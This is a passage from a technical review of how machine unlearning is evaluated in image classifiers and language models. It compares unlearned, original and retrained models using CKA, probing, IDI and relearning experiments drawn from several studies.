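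O'Brien and colleagues offer their public suite of models as a test-bed for unlearning, though unlearning isn't the paper's main subject. The suite combines data filtering with safeguards applied after pretraining. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains small additional weights at six layers to push the activations for harmful text to a right angle with the original ones, while keeping the activations for harmless text as they were. For knowledge that came from pretraining, the suite would supply the three models that a CKA comparison needs: an unfiltered model, the same model after circuit breaking, and a filtered model.

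The filtered and unfiltered models come from separate training runs, so they would differ even if the filter had removed nothing. Measuring how much would require training a second filtered model from another seed, for another 550 billion tokens.

### Two retrained models also differ

Retraining an image classifier several times is practical, and Dolgova and colleagues show why more than one retrained model is needed. They chose one retrained model as the reference, then computed its linear CKA with other retrained models and with the models produced by eight unlearning methods.

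For ViT-Tiny, the independently retrained models were much closer to the reference than any unlearned model was, so the unlearned models clearly fell short of retraining. For ResNet-56, the retrained models resembled each other much less. One method, AMUN, which fine-tunes the model on adversarially altered copies of the forget-set images, came as close to the reference as another retrained model did, or slightly closer. AMUN therefore looks as good as retraining here, but the retrained models differ too much from each other for the comparison to establish that.

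Shared pretrained weights are a likely reason for the contrast. The ViT-Tiny models all started from the same ImageNet-21k weights and trained for 50 passes at a low learning rate, while the paper mentions no pretraining for ResNet-56 and reports 200 passes at a high rate. But the architectures also differ, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the shared start. If the shared start is the reason, language models fine-tuned only on the retain data should also resemble each other closely, and CKA with one of them should be a stricter test.

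An unlearned model can score higher than a second retrained model without being a better match in any useful sense. Suppose each retrained model has two features, one shared by all retrained models and one unique to its own run, each with a variance of 1. Two retrained models then have a CKA of 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. An unlearned model with only the shared feature scores 0.71 with either of them, like the model with one of two features in the earlier example, and it scores higher because it has fewer features. Something similar could explain AMUN's result.

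Dolgova and colleagues train groups of 20 models from different seeds and compare the features that recur across each group, rather than relying on a single reference model. To check their measure, they apply it to two independent groups of retrained models, which should be close together. The two groups come out closer as their size grows from 10 models to 30.

### The AI Engram protocol

A remedy that takes less compute is to keep the ordinary pairwise score and also report it for pairs of retrained models, as Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) do in *AI Engram*. The paper proposes removing a class from a network with a single calculation on its weights. It tests this method on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, using one class as the forget set in each case.

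They first choose the settings of each unlearning method, then run it with five random seeds, using original and retrained models from corresponding seeds. Finally, they score the retrained model by comparing retrained models from different seeds, which gives what they call a realistic upper bound. They do this for CKA as well, where the bound is below 1. They also compare original models from different seeds, so the original model's similarity to the original is below 1 too.

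The paper plots its CKA values without listing them, but it does list scores for an accuracy measure called tug-of-war, which show how much the bound matters. Tug-of-war takes the accuracy gap between an unlearned and a retrained model on each of the forget, retain and test sets, subtracts each gap from 1 and multiplies the three results. On CIFAR-10, retrained models scored 0.999 against each other, so the bound hardly matters. On CIFAR-100, they scored only 0.985, so SalUn's 0.980 is 0.020 short of a perfect score but only 0.005 short of what a second retrained model achieves.

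At one setting, the paper's own method scored 0.988 on CIFAR-100, above the realistic upper bound. The bound is therefore an estimate of a typical score between retrained models, which a method can exceed.

Kwon and colleagues also used the retrained model to tune every method, choosing the settings with the highest tug-of-war score. This is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but a company that wants to avoid retraining would have no retrained model to tune against, so its results could be worse than the published ones.

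### Why a CKA of 0.90 means nothing by itself

Suppose an unlearned classifier has a CKA of 0.90 with a retrained one. The table gives five invented settings where this could happen. The last column shows how much of the gap between the original model's score and the upper bound the method has closed. In the first row, this is (0.90 − 0.70)/(0.91 − 0.70), or 95%.

| Original with retrained | Retrained with retrained | Unlearned with retrained | Gap closed | Reading |
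|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 95% | Nearly as close as a second retrained model |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0% | No closer than the original was |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −350% | Further away than the original was |
| 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% | Too small a gap to measure |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 200% | Closer than a second retrained model, so not explained by retraining alone |

In the third row, the method made the activations less like a retrained model's than they were before unlearning. The apparent complete success in the fourth row rests on a total gap of 0.01, which chance differences between seeds could easily produce. Dolgova and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they removed one class from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Under their own measure, most of the unlearned models stayed close to the original, and the methods differed so little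 that the researchers declined to rank them closely.

To interpret such a table, readers need the range of the upper-bound scores as well as their average. Five retrained models make ten pairs, and if the scores of those pairs run from 0.86 to 0.94, an unlearned model at 0.90 is within the normal range and one at 0.84 is outside it. The original and retrained models being compared also need different seeds, because shared starting weights may make them more similar, and the original would then look closer to the target than it is.

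The percentage in the table also overstates partial progress because CKA is a cosine, which changes slowly near 1. If we ignore seed variation, an original model with a CKA of 0.70 to the retrained model is about 46 degrees from it. An unlearned model halfway between them, at 23 degrees, would score 0.92 and appear to have closed 74% of the gap.

### A retrained model still knows things about the forget set

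Deleting a document doesn't remove information that also appears in other documents. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark around this problem. Its five documents describe 120 invented professors, and each document uses a different style, such as a career timeline, an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in only one, 12 per document. The forget set is the timeline document, which describes 72 professors, but the retain set still describes 60 of them.

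Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on all five documents and another on only the four in the retain set. They then scored each model from 0 to 100 on how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones.

| Model | Professors found only in the forget set | Professors found in all five documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retain-only fine-tuned | 5.2 | 98.3 |
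| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 |

The retain-only fine-tuned model lost almost everything that only the forget set contained and almost nothing else. None of the nine unlearning methods came close. Gradient ascent removed the most forget-only knowledge but also about half of the shared knowledge. RMU kept the most shared knowledge but also the most forget-only knowledge. These scores measure the models' outputs and depend on when each method stopped, which was the first epoch in which the score on professors found only in the retain set fell below 70.

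The same overlap could make a comparison of activations misleading. If a researcher used the whole timeline document as test inputs, both the original and the retain-only fine-tuned model would know five-sixths of the professors tested. The two models could look very similar before any unlearning, and the 12 professors that matter would contribute little to the score. A fair test would use those 12 separately.

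Overlap also means that 50% is no longer the ideal result for a membership inference attack. In DUSK, the timeline document should score as more familiar than text about entirely new professors even on the retain-only fine-tuned model, because that model has already learned about most of the people in the document. Jeung and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the attack's results on an unlearned model and on the retain-only fine-tuned model.

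Retrained image classifiers can also partly recognise a forgotten class, as Jeon and colleagues' experiment with new heads showed. Kwon and colleagues clustered each model's activations and measured how well the clusters separated images of the forgotten class from the rest, on a scale where 0 is no separation and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models scored 0.410, while unlearning with random labels gave 0.996 and gradient ascent gave 0.037. The paper's table marks lower scores as better, but the paper also compares scores with retraining, and by that comparison gradient ascent overshot by 0.373.

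Some of the reference model's abilities come from pretraining. Dolgova and colleagues froze their ViT-Tiny models and trained a new last layer on Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower. The model fine-tuned without 20% of CIFAR-100 reached 90.29% accuracy, compared with 89.71% for the original. Much of that ability probably comes from features learned on ImageNet-21k, which deleting CIFAR-100 data would not be expected to remove.

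A forget set can also cut across classes. In another experiment, Dolgova and colleagues removed about 2,300 images, made up of fish and aquatic mammals with blue borders and trees and flowers with green ones. A model retrained without them is still trained on other images of fish and trees, but it may rely less on background colour to predict the class. A test of ordinary accuracy could therefore miss the effect of the deletion entirely.

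O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the removed knowledge when it was supplied in context, for example by a search tool. A filtered model's activations may therefore encode a fact because the test input states it. To find out what remains from training, researchers have to use inputs that require the fact without stating it.

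## Do unlearned image classifiers come to resemble retrained ones?

In most tests, unlearned classifiers don't come to resemble retrained ones, and many unlearning methods leave a classifier less like a retrained one than it was before. Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier studies had mostly removed a single class from a dataset a tenth of that size or smaller. Kim and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 from scratch on the whole collection and another on the 900 classes left after they removed 100 at random. They then applied nine unlearning methods to the first model.

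### A hundred classes removed from ImageNet

The nine methods include gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn. Fine-tuning here means continuing to train the original model on the retain set. Pseudo-labelling trains on the forgotten images, but labels each one with the retained class that the original model gives the highest probability. DUCK and SCAR move the activations of each forgotten image towards the average for the nearest wrong class, and contrastive unlearning mixes them with the activations of retained images. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set.

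The test inputs come from outside ImageNet. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object, CUB has 200 species of bird, and DomainNet-126 has 126 kinds of object in photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. The table shows each model's accuracy on the ImageNet training images, followed by the CKA between its encoder's output and the retrained model's.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes (%) | Accuracy, retained classes (%) | CKA, Office-Home | CKA, CUB | CKA, DomainNet |
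|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 0.916 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 | 79.5 | 0.876 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 | 73.9 | 0.856 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| SCAR | 4.2 | 80.5 | 0.742 | 0.654 | 0.588 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 0.689 | 0.638 | 0.528 |
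| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Random labels | 6.3 | 14.3 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.047 |

Before any unlearning, the original model has an average CKA of 0.846. Pseudo-labelling raises the average to 0.869 and DUCK raises it to 0.863, while the other seven methods lower it. Accuracy is a poor indicator of these drops. SCAR's accuracy looks respectable, at 80.5% on the retained classes and 4.2% on the forgotten ones, but its average CKA is 0.661.

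Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn badly damaged the encoder, leaving it far from both the retrained model and the original. Kim and colleagues measured the damage with a nearest-neighbour test, in which a new image takes the majority label among the five labelled images with the most similar activations. On Office-Home the original encoder reached 80.3% and the retrained one 77.3%, but gradient ascent got 29.7%, SalUn 38.5% and random labels 44.0%. A membership attack still classified 98% of the forgotten images as unseen after gradient ascent, close to the 100% for the retrained model. Random labels and SalUn had done well on accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the damage seems to appear at larger scale.

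Kim and colleagues also measured each unlearned model's similarity to the original, and all nine were closer to it than to the retrained model. They take this as a sign of failure, but the criterion may be too strict. An unlearned model starts out as the original and keeps whatever features its random seed produced. Those features have nothing to do with the forget set, and the formal goal doesn't require removing them. A model with no trace of the 100 classes could still be closer to the model it came from than to one from a separate training run.

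The paper's tables give the retrained model a score of 1, which is what it would get if compared with itself, so they don't show how similar two retrained models would be. If two retrained models scored 0.90 against each other, pseudo-labelling would have closed about 40% of the gap, compared with 15% if they scored 1.

### Removing the classes that the test depends on

Some of the similarity between the original and retrained models comes from features that ImageNet classes share. A network that never saw one breed of dog still learns about fur and ears from the others. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second kind of forget set by averaging the encoder's activations for each class, ranking the ImageNet classes by cosine similarity to the classes in one of the other collections, and removing the 100 most similar.

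When the forget set was chosen to match the birds in CUB, the CKA between the original and retrained models on those birds was 0.697, compared with 0.821 when random classes were removed. With 300 classes removed, it was 0.596 for the matched classes and 0.768 for random ones. Seed variation affects both comparisons similarly, so most of the extra drop must come from which classes were removed.

The nearest-neighbour test on the birds is the best evidence in the paper. The original encoder identified 43.4% of them and the retrained one only 23.9%, so the removed classes had supplied much of the original's ability to tell birds apart. The encoder still identified 37.3% after pseudo-labelling, 34.5% after fine-tuning and 33.6% after DUCK. These methods kept between 50% and 70% of the advantage from the removed classes, although accuracy on those classes was only 0.7% after pseudo-labelling.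 With 300 classes removed, the retrained model fell to 14.0%, while the pseudo-labelled one was still at 35.8%.

The objection about seeds is weak here because nearest-neighbour accuracy doesn't depend on how a model arranges its features. In the random-class test, the retrained model's accuracy on birds also varied by only about 0.3 points over five runs.

Some methods instead removed more than retraining did. SCRUB's encoder identified 5.3% of the birds and contrastive unlearning's identified 13.7%, both less than the retrained model did, and their CKA with that model was 0.331 and 0.052 respectively. Kim and colleagues had tuned the training settings on random classes and reused them here, so poor tuning may explain part of these low scores. Contrastive unlearning's CKA rose to 0.725 when the forget set grew to 300 classes, which would be surprising if the method had a fundamental flaw.

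Kim and colleagues combine the two measurements into a score called AGR. If G is the gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy between a model and the retrained one, then

$$\mathrm{AGR}=(1-G)\times\mathrm{CKA}(\text{model},\text{retrained}).$$

In the random-class test, DUCK has an AGR of 0.85, pseudo-labelling 0.84, fine-tuning 0.81 and contrastive unlearning 0.78. The table omits the original model's AGR, but the components listed for that model give (1 − 0.038) × 0.846, or 0.81. The original model, with no unlearning, would therefore tie with fine-tuning and beat six of the nine methods.

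AGR separates the models better when the forget set matches the birds, where the original model would score 0.56, against 0.65 for pseudo-labelling and 0.71 for DUCK. The paper also reports a harmonic mean of AGR and an accuracy score. In the random-class test, this would put the original model near the bottom at about 0.09, level with SalUn and just above gradient ascent (0.08) and random labels (0.06). However, the original model scores this low because it still recognises the forgotten classes, which an ordinary accuracy test would have shown.

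The results on two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, follow the same pattern, with pseudo-labelling and contrastive unlearning ahead and gradient ascent far behind. They are weaker evidence about retraining because both networks, like Dolgova and colleagues' ViT-Tiny models, started from ImageNet-21k weights. Even the "retrained" versions had therefore probably been trained on the forgotten classes.

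### What a class looks like to a model that never saw it

Kim and colleagues plotted the encoder's activations with t-SNE, which projects long vectors into two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. In the retrained ResNet-50, the forgotten classes formed clean clusters, much as they did in the original model, even though the retrained model's training data did not include them. After unlearning with gradient ascent, random labels or SalUn, these classes were scattered across the whole plot.

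Jeon and colleagues got a different result from the same kind of plot when they removed one class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. The retrained model scattered the forgotten class over several clusters, and gradient ascent produced a similar scatter. Random labels and SalUn left the class in a tight group, as in the original model.

The number of remaining classes probably explains the difference. A network trained on 900 classes of photographs learns many features that would group images of an unseen class together, while one trained on nine classes of small pictures learns few. Scattering the forgotten images may therefore match retraining on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and checking this requires a retrained model. A t-SNE plot is also only suggestive, because its layout depends on the settings and the images chosen.

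### Forgetting in the last layer

Some unlearning methods may change a classifier's outputs but leave its encoder intact because they mainly change the last layer. To test this, Kim and colleagues reran the methods with only the last layer free to change. They compared each fully unlearned model with its last-layer-only version, both by CKA and by how closely each model's accuracy matched the retrained model's. For the methods that left the encoder intact, the CKA was high and the two versions matched the retrained model's accuracy about equally well, with a fairly small difference between their scores.

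The CKA half of this test adds little beyond a comparison with the original model, because a model with only its last layer changed still has the original encoder. The more informative accuracy half shows that changing one layer was enough to get most of the output score. Kim and colleagues call this shortcut learning, because the objective depends only on outputs and adjusting the last layer is the easiest way to satisfy it. They tried a faster optimizer (Nesterov momentum) on pseudo-labelling to escape the shortcut, but it made almost no difference.

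Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar explanation in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, using theory and experiments on several current methods. They attribute much of the methods' apparent success to "feature–classifier misalignment", meaning that the activations still separate the classes well but the last layer no longer lines up with them. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen activations (a linear probe) recovered close to the original accuracy.

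The argument relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The activations for each class cluster around their average, these averages are separated by equal angles, and the last layer's weights for each class point in the direction of that class's average. In the ideal case with ten classes and all vectors scaled to length 1, the directions of any two classes have a dot product of −1/9. An image of a ship then scores 1 for "ship" and about −0.11 for every other class.

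If we reverse the weights for "ship" and leave the encoder alone, an image of a ship scores −1 for "ship" and −0.11 for each of the other nine classes. An image of a cat still scores 1 for "cat", and its score for "ship" rises only from −0.11 to 0.11, so its label doesn't change. As in the earlier toy classifier, accuracy on ships drops to zero and the activations don't change. Gao and colleagues prove a result of this kind and confirm it by fine-tuning only the classifier.

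To fix this, they build the last layer from the class averages, so it can't drift away from the activations. Unlearning then has to change the activations to change the answers. They report that this reduces the information about the forgotten data while keeping accuracy high on the rest of the data.

A high probe result should be compared with a retrained model's before it counts as proof of suppression. A new head on a retrained CIFAR-10 encoder reached up to 41%, and the clusters Kim and colleagues found suggest that a retrained ImageNet encoder would do much better on classes it had never seen.

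### Measuring the information that remains

Jeon and colleagues turned the probing idea into a score, the Information Difference Index (IDI). It uses mutual information to measure how much knowing a layer's activations Z reduces uncertainty about a label Y, which is 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for the rest.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it. They freeze the network up to a given layer, replace the layers above with fresh random weights, and train those to match each image's activations to the right value of Y. The better the new layers can do this, the more information the frozen part must contain. The estimate is a lower bound, since a better-trained detector might find more. They repeat this for the unlearned (u), original (o) and retrained (r) models and calculate

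$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\left[I(Z_\ell^{u};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell\left[I(Z_\ell^{o};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]},$$

where the sum runs over layers, in practice the last few blocks. A score of 1 means that as much information remains as in the original model, and 0 means as much as in a retrained one. If the information adds up to 2.0 in the original, 1.6 in the retrained model and 1.9 in the unlearned one, the IDI is 0.75. Subtracting the retrained model's value is what makes the score useful, because it allows for features that any model would learn.

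When the forget set was one class of CIFAR-10, the edit that changed only the head scored exactly 1, though it had passed the output tests. SalUn scored 0.936, random labels 0.830, fine-tuning 0.671 and gradient ascent 0.334. SCRUB scored −0.056, meaning slightly less information remained than in the retrained model. The ranking agreed with how well each encoder could recognise the forgotten class when given a new head.

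The rankings don't carry over well between tasks. With five classes removed from ImageNet, fine-tuning improved to 0.102, SCRUB worsened to 0.517 and random labels scored 1.002. When the forget set was 500 random images from each CIFAR-10 class, random labels scored 0.084 and gradient ascent scored 0.924. Someone who relied on one-class results could easily choose a bad method for another task.

IDI is also narrower than CKA, and although it detects leftover information well, it is a poor measure of resemblance. It measures only how well the forget set can be told apart from everything else, so a model could score 0 and differ from a retrained one in every other respect. The score adds up signed differences across layers, so too much information in one block can cancel too little in another. It also does not distinguish damage from forgetting. An untrained ResNet-18 with random weights scored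 −1.281 on CIFAR-10.

### Methods built to change the encoder

If output-based objectives leave the encoder alone, an obvious response is to write objectives for the encoder. Le and colleagues designed POUR around neural collapse. Each class has one direction in the activations, so removing a class means removing its direction. With w as the last layer's weights for the forgotten class, the projection

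$$P=I-\frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}$$

sets the component along w to zero. They prove that the remaining class directions, once rescaled, are again at equal angles, as they would be in an ideal network trained on one class fewer.

POUR-P applies this projection on top of an unchanged encoder, so anyone with the weights could remove it. POUR-D trains the encoder itself on the forgotten images until its activations match the projected ones.

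Le and colleagues score the unlearned model with CKA, separately on forgotten and retained images, and call the harmonic mean of the two scores the Representation Unlearning Score. They compute it against the retrained model and, as a substitute, against the original model. These are the scores against the retrained model for a ResNet-18 that had to forget one class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, forgotten | CIFAR-10, retained | CIFAR-10, combined | CIFAR-100, forgotten | CIFAR-100, retained | CIFAR-100, combined |
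|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| POUR-D | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Random labels | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

POUR-D has the highest combined score of any method that uses only the forget set, and the paper presents it as the state of the art on that basis. It looks much less impressive against the original model, gaining 0.05 on CIFAR-10, which is more than the variation between runs, and losing 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning on the retain set, a method with no theory behind it, came far closer to the retrained model on CIFAR-10, but it uses data that POUR assumes is unavailable.

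Le and colleagues interpret the 0.60 on CIFAR-100's forgotten class as a sign that the dataset's classes are more entangled. Sample size may also contribute, because a CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, compared with 5,000 for a CIFAR-10 class, and the ordinary CKA formula gives higher scores when there are few inputs.

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, extend the changes deeper into the network by attaching small extra modules to its intermediate stages. Two of the three also worked on the ImageNet study, and the task is the same, removing 100 random classes from a ResNet-50. At every stage, their method pulls the activations of forgotten images towards those of retained images and trains a classifier on the retain set, with more weight on the later stages.

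Erase at the Core's results look excellent on information, with an IDI of 0.051, compared with 0.403 for contrastive unlearning and 0.778 for pseudo-labelling. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues built, gets 0.867 here, although it scored 0.040 in their own five-class ImageNet test. Erase at the Core has zero accuracy on forgotten classes and 73.8% test accuracy on retained classes, compared with 77.6% for the retrained model.

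For CKA, however, the table compares each model with the original model and marks lower scores as better. Erase at the Core scores 0.387, while the retrained model scores 0.862. A method that matched retraining would score about 0.86 and, on this measure, rank below random labels, which scored 0.034 and destroyed the network's accuracy.

The two CKA scores show that Erase at the Core moved the model away from the retrained one. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so the original model's angles to the retrained and unlearned models limit the angle between those two. The original is about 30 degrees from the retrained model and about 67 degrees from the unlearned one. The unlearned and retrained models must therefore be at least 37 degrees apart, which caps their CKA at 0.80, below the 0.86 between the original and retrained models. This limit still holds if the published scores are averages over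 several layers. The method removed roughly the right amount of information about which images to forget, but it rearranged the activations far more than retraining does.

### Staying close, or leaving without arriving

In these results, unlearned models fail to resemble the retrained model in two ways. Pseudo-labelling, DUCK and fine-tuning produce models that stay close to the original and keep much of what it learned from the forgotten classes. Other methods move the model away from the original without making it resemble the retrained one. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn do this on ImageNet, and the resulting representations aren't useful. Erase at the Core also does this, but its encoder still works.

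Kim and colleagues attribute the second kind of failure to objectives with no upper limit. Gradient ascent can keep raising the loss on the forget set, and SCRUB can keep increasing its disagreement with the original model, until the whole encoder breaks down. They also tried adding random noise, a standard ingredient of formal privacy guarantees, during pseudo-labelling. Small amounts changed almost nothing, but by a noise level of 0.1, similarity to the original model, similarity to the retrained model and nearest-neighbour accuracy had all collapsed. No noise level moved the model away from the original and towards the retrained one.

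A more basic problem is that hardly any of these objectives contain information about what a retrained model would look like. Contrastive unlearning and Erase at the Core push forgotten images in among the retained ones, whereas the retrained ImageNet model gave the forgotten classes their own clusters. Fine-tuning is the closest to retraining, since it uses the same data and the same loss, and it did best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its 40 passes through the data were apparently too few to remove the old features, and they took 1,200 minutes, about a quarter of the time for full retraining. The AMUN result on ResNet-56, which matched a second retrained model, remains an exception, but retrained models in that setting differ greatly from one another.

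### How much of this applies to language models?

Removing a class from a classifier is an unusually large and clean deletion. The class has its own output, its own row of weights in the last layer and, under neural collapse, its own direction in the activations. A fact about one person in a language model has none of these. The model's last layer scores tokens, and the tokens in the answer also appear in many other sentences, so reversing the weights for "Spain" to suppress a birthplace would break a lot of ordinary text. The particular shortcut in Gao and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't transfer. But an edit in a late layer that responds only to certain questions could have the same effect, and any objective that depends only on outputs creates the same incentive for it.

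Kim and colleagues doubt that CKA could detect the removal of a single example even in image classifiers, and they limit their framework to whole classes. CKA might therefore also miss the loss of one fact from a language model, so finding a high CKA after removing a few facts would show much less than the ImageNet study did.

Facts make a cleaner test than image classes in one respect. An encoder can recognise a bird it never trained on because birds share features, but an invented author's date of birth can't be inferred from anything else. The retain-only fine-tuned model in the DUSK benchmark had almost no knowledge of the professors who appeared only in the forget set, whereas retrained classifiers kept much of their ability on forgotten classes. It should therefore be easier to distinguish a language model that has lost a fact from one that still stores it but doesn't output it, provided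 the test examines the right positions in the text.

The risk of damage probably carries over best to language models, since unrestrained gradient ascent ruins them as well as image encoders. The rankings of unlearning methods carry over least, because they already change within the same family of models depending on whether the dataset is CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, whether the model forgets one class or a hundred, and whether it forgets whole classes or random images.

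## What does unlearning do to the activations of language models?

A single removal request changes a language model's activations very little, while a hundred requests at a high learning rate can severely disrupt them. Xu and colleagues measured both extremes and several cases in between by comparing each unlearned model with its original, layer by layer. They did not train a model without the forget set.

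### How the comparison worked

Most of the experiments tested unlearning of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in Yi-6B, or of mathematics problems in Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers mainly tested gradient ascent, NPO and random labels. They also ran versions of gradient ascent and NPO with an extra term to protect the retain set.

Single unlearning handles one removal request, while continual unlearning handles up to 100 in sequence, starting each from the model that resulted from the previous one. Continual unlearning is closer to what a company faces when it gets deletion requests all year.

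For relearning, the unlearned models were then briefly fine-tuned on the forget set, retained data or unrelated data. In each case, the text was about as long as the forget set.

The researchers then gave the original, unlearned and relearned models the same inputs and computed linear CKA with the original at every layer. They added three other measures:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal component of the original model's activations and that of the changed model's.
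- PCA shift here covers the original model's first two principal components instead of only the first. Averaging the distance moved over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.
- Fisher information is, for each weight, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the text. A large value means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the model's predictions.

### Four kinds of forgetting

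Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if accuracy collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set. They call it reversible if relearning brings forget-set accuracy almost back to its original level. The table shows a Yi-6B example of each combination. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Kind of forgetting | Example | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) | CKA with the original |
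|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent with a retain-set term | 66–71 | About 77 | Close to 1 at every layer throughout |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 | Mostly stays high, and recovers with relearning |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 | Almost 0 in most layers, and stays there |
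| Irreversible, not catastrophic | 50 requests, gradient ascent on selected weights | 27.8 | 31.5 | Not reported |

The paper shows CKA as curves, so the last column describes their shape. The curves for a single request come from plain gradient ascent, without the retain-set term.

The model unlearned with random labels also recovered to about 77% after a single unlearning request. At that stage, the original model's main directions were almost intact. PCA similarity dipped slightly in the shallow and final layers, and relearning removed the dips.

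In the second row, Yi-6B scored 6.2% on the retain set after 100 requests and 0% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems on which it had originally scored 39.6%. Relearning on the abstracts and code restored these scores to 65.0% and 39.9%. Brief training on abstracts and code can't have taught the model to solve word problems, so that ability must have survived unlearning in some form. This is good evidence that unlearning suppressed a general ability, but not that it suppressed anything in the forget set.

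The paper explains the pattern by treating unlearning as a change added to each layer's weights. Multiplying out the layers gives some terms that contain one change and others that contain several. When the changes are small, the single-change terms dominate, and a change near the output can distort the probabilities without altering the layers below. When the changes are large and affect many layers, the terms with several changes build up and the damage spreads. This is an intuition rather than a proof, because the expansion leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers.

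Recovering the model required changing its weights. On a similar model whose forget-set accuracy had dropped to zero, the researchers tried compressing the weights to four bits, rephrasing the prompts, adding a jailbreak prefix and putting five forget-set examples in the prompt. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, while relearning raised it to 78.2%.

The model in the third row is broken. Its Fisher information dropped by several orders of magnitude in the middle and deep layers, and relearning didn't restore it. Its membership inference score fell from 70.8 to 26.1 after unlearning, then rose to 74.5 after relearning. By that measure, the relearned model retained more of its training data than the original model, even though it predicted almost nothing correctly. NPO did less damage under the same conditions. Its CKA stayed higher, and relearning raised its forget-set accuracy from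 37.8% to 57.0%.

The fourth row would be the ideal result, but Xu and colleagues call it only seemingly irreversible. They obtained it with WAGLE, which restricts changes to the most influential weights, and they relearned only on retained or unrelated data, which makes the test much easier to pass. In a separate gradient-ascent run, relearning on text amounting to 10% of the forget set's size raised forget-set accuracy from 0% to 67.3% when the text came from the forget set, but only to 0.02% when it was unrelated. The example in the table also lost 14 points of retain-set accuracy, which is a large loss for a supposedly non-catastrophic case.

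The boundaries between these categories are loose elsewhere too. The paper's example of reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting under repeated requests is NPO after six requests at the higher learning rate. The model's forget-set accuracy was 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after relearning, so relearning restored none of the lost accuracy.

### What a comparison with the original model can establish

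Comparing every model with the original works well for detecting a return to the old state. If relearning restores both accuracy and CKA, the model is roughly back where it started. The comparison can also reveal damage. A model retrained without the forget set would still do well on the retain set, so an unlearned model with a CKA near 0 and a retain-set accuracy of 2% can't resemble the retrained model.

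An unlearned model's CKA with the original model can't show that the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the data. The forget set is a tiny part of what Yi-6B trained on, so a model retrained without it might also have a CKA close to 1 with the original, apart from seed variation. If an unlearned and a retrained model each had a CKA of 0.99 with the original, their CKA with each other could be anywhere from 0.96 to 1.

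The accuracy figures also lack a comparison with a model that never saw the forget set. Since that set consists of abstracts and code, accuracy presumably means the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. A language model that had never seen the abstracts would still predict many of their words, but its score is unknown. If it scored 75%, a drop from 78.9% to 66% would be too much forgetting, and if it scored 60%, too little.

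Relearning on unrelated text avoids teaching the model the contents of the forget set again. Xu and colleagues used as much unrelated text as there was forget-set text, and forget-set accuracy rose from 0% to 65.7%. But unlearning had also damaged the model's general ability, and repairing that would bring back much of the accuracy on any ordinary text. The experiment lacked a control model that never saw the forget set and was damaged and repaired in the same way.

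A control would also help explain why relearning sometimes raised forget-set accuracy above its original level, to 83.8% in the best case. The paper suggests that unlearning may act as a kind of regularizer that improves the model's features. A simpler explanation is that relearning trains the model on the forget set again, which might have raised the original model's accuracy just as much.

The paper's TOFU appendix doesn't include a retain-only fine-tuned model, although TOFU was the obvious benchmark for adding one. It reports only the mean PCA distance from the original model, for gradient ascent at three learning rates. At the lowest rate, the distance was 0.51 after unlearning and 0.27 after relearning. At the highest, it was 11.96 after unlearning and 11.02 after relearning. The paper attributes the much larger distances for abstracts and code to TOFU's entries being short and repetitive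 by comparison. Existing comparisons with retain-only fine-tuned language models use activation patching.

### Telling an unlearned model from its original

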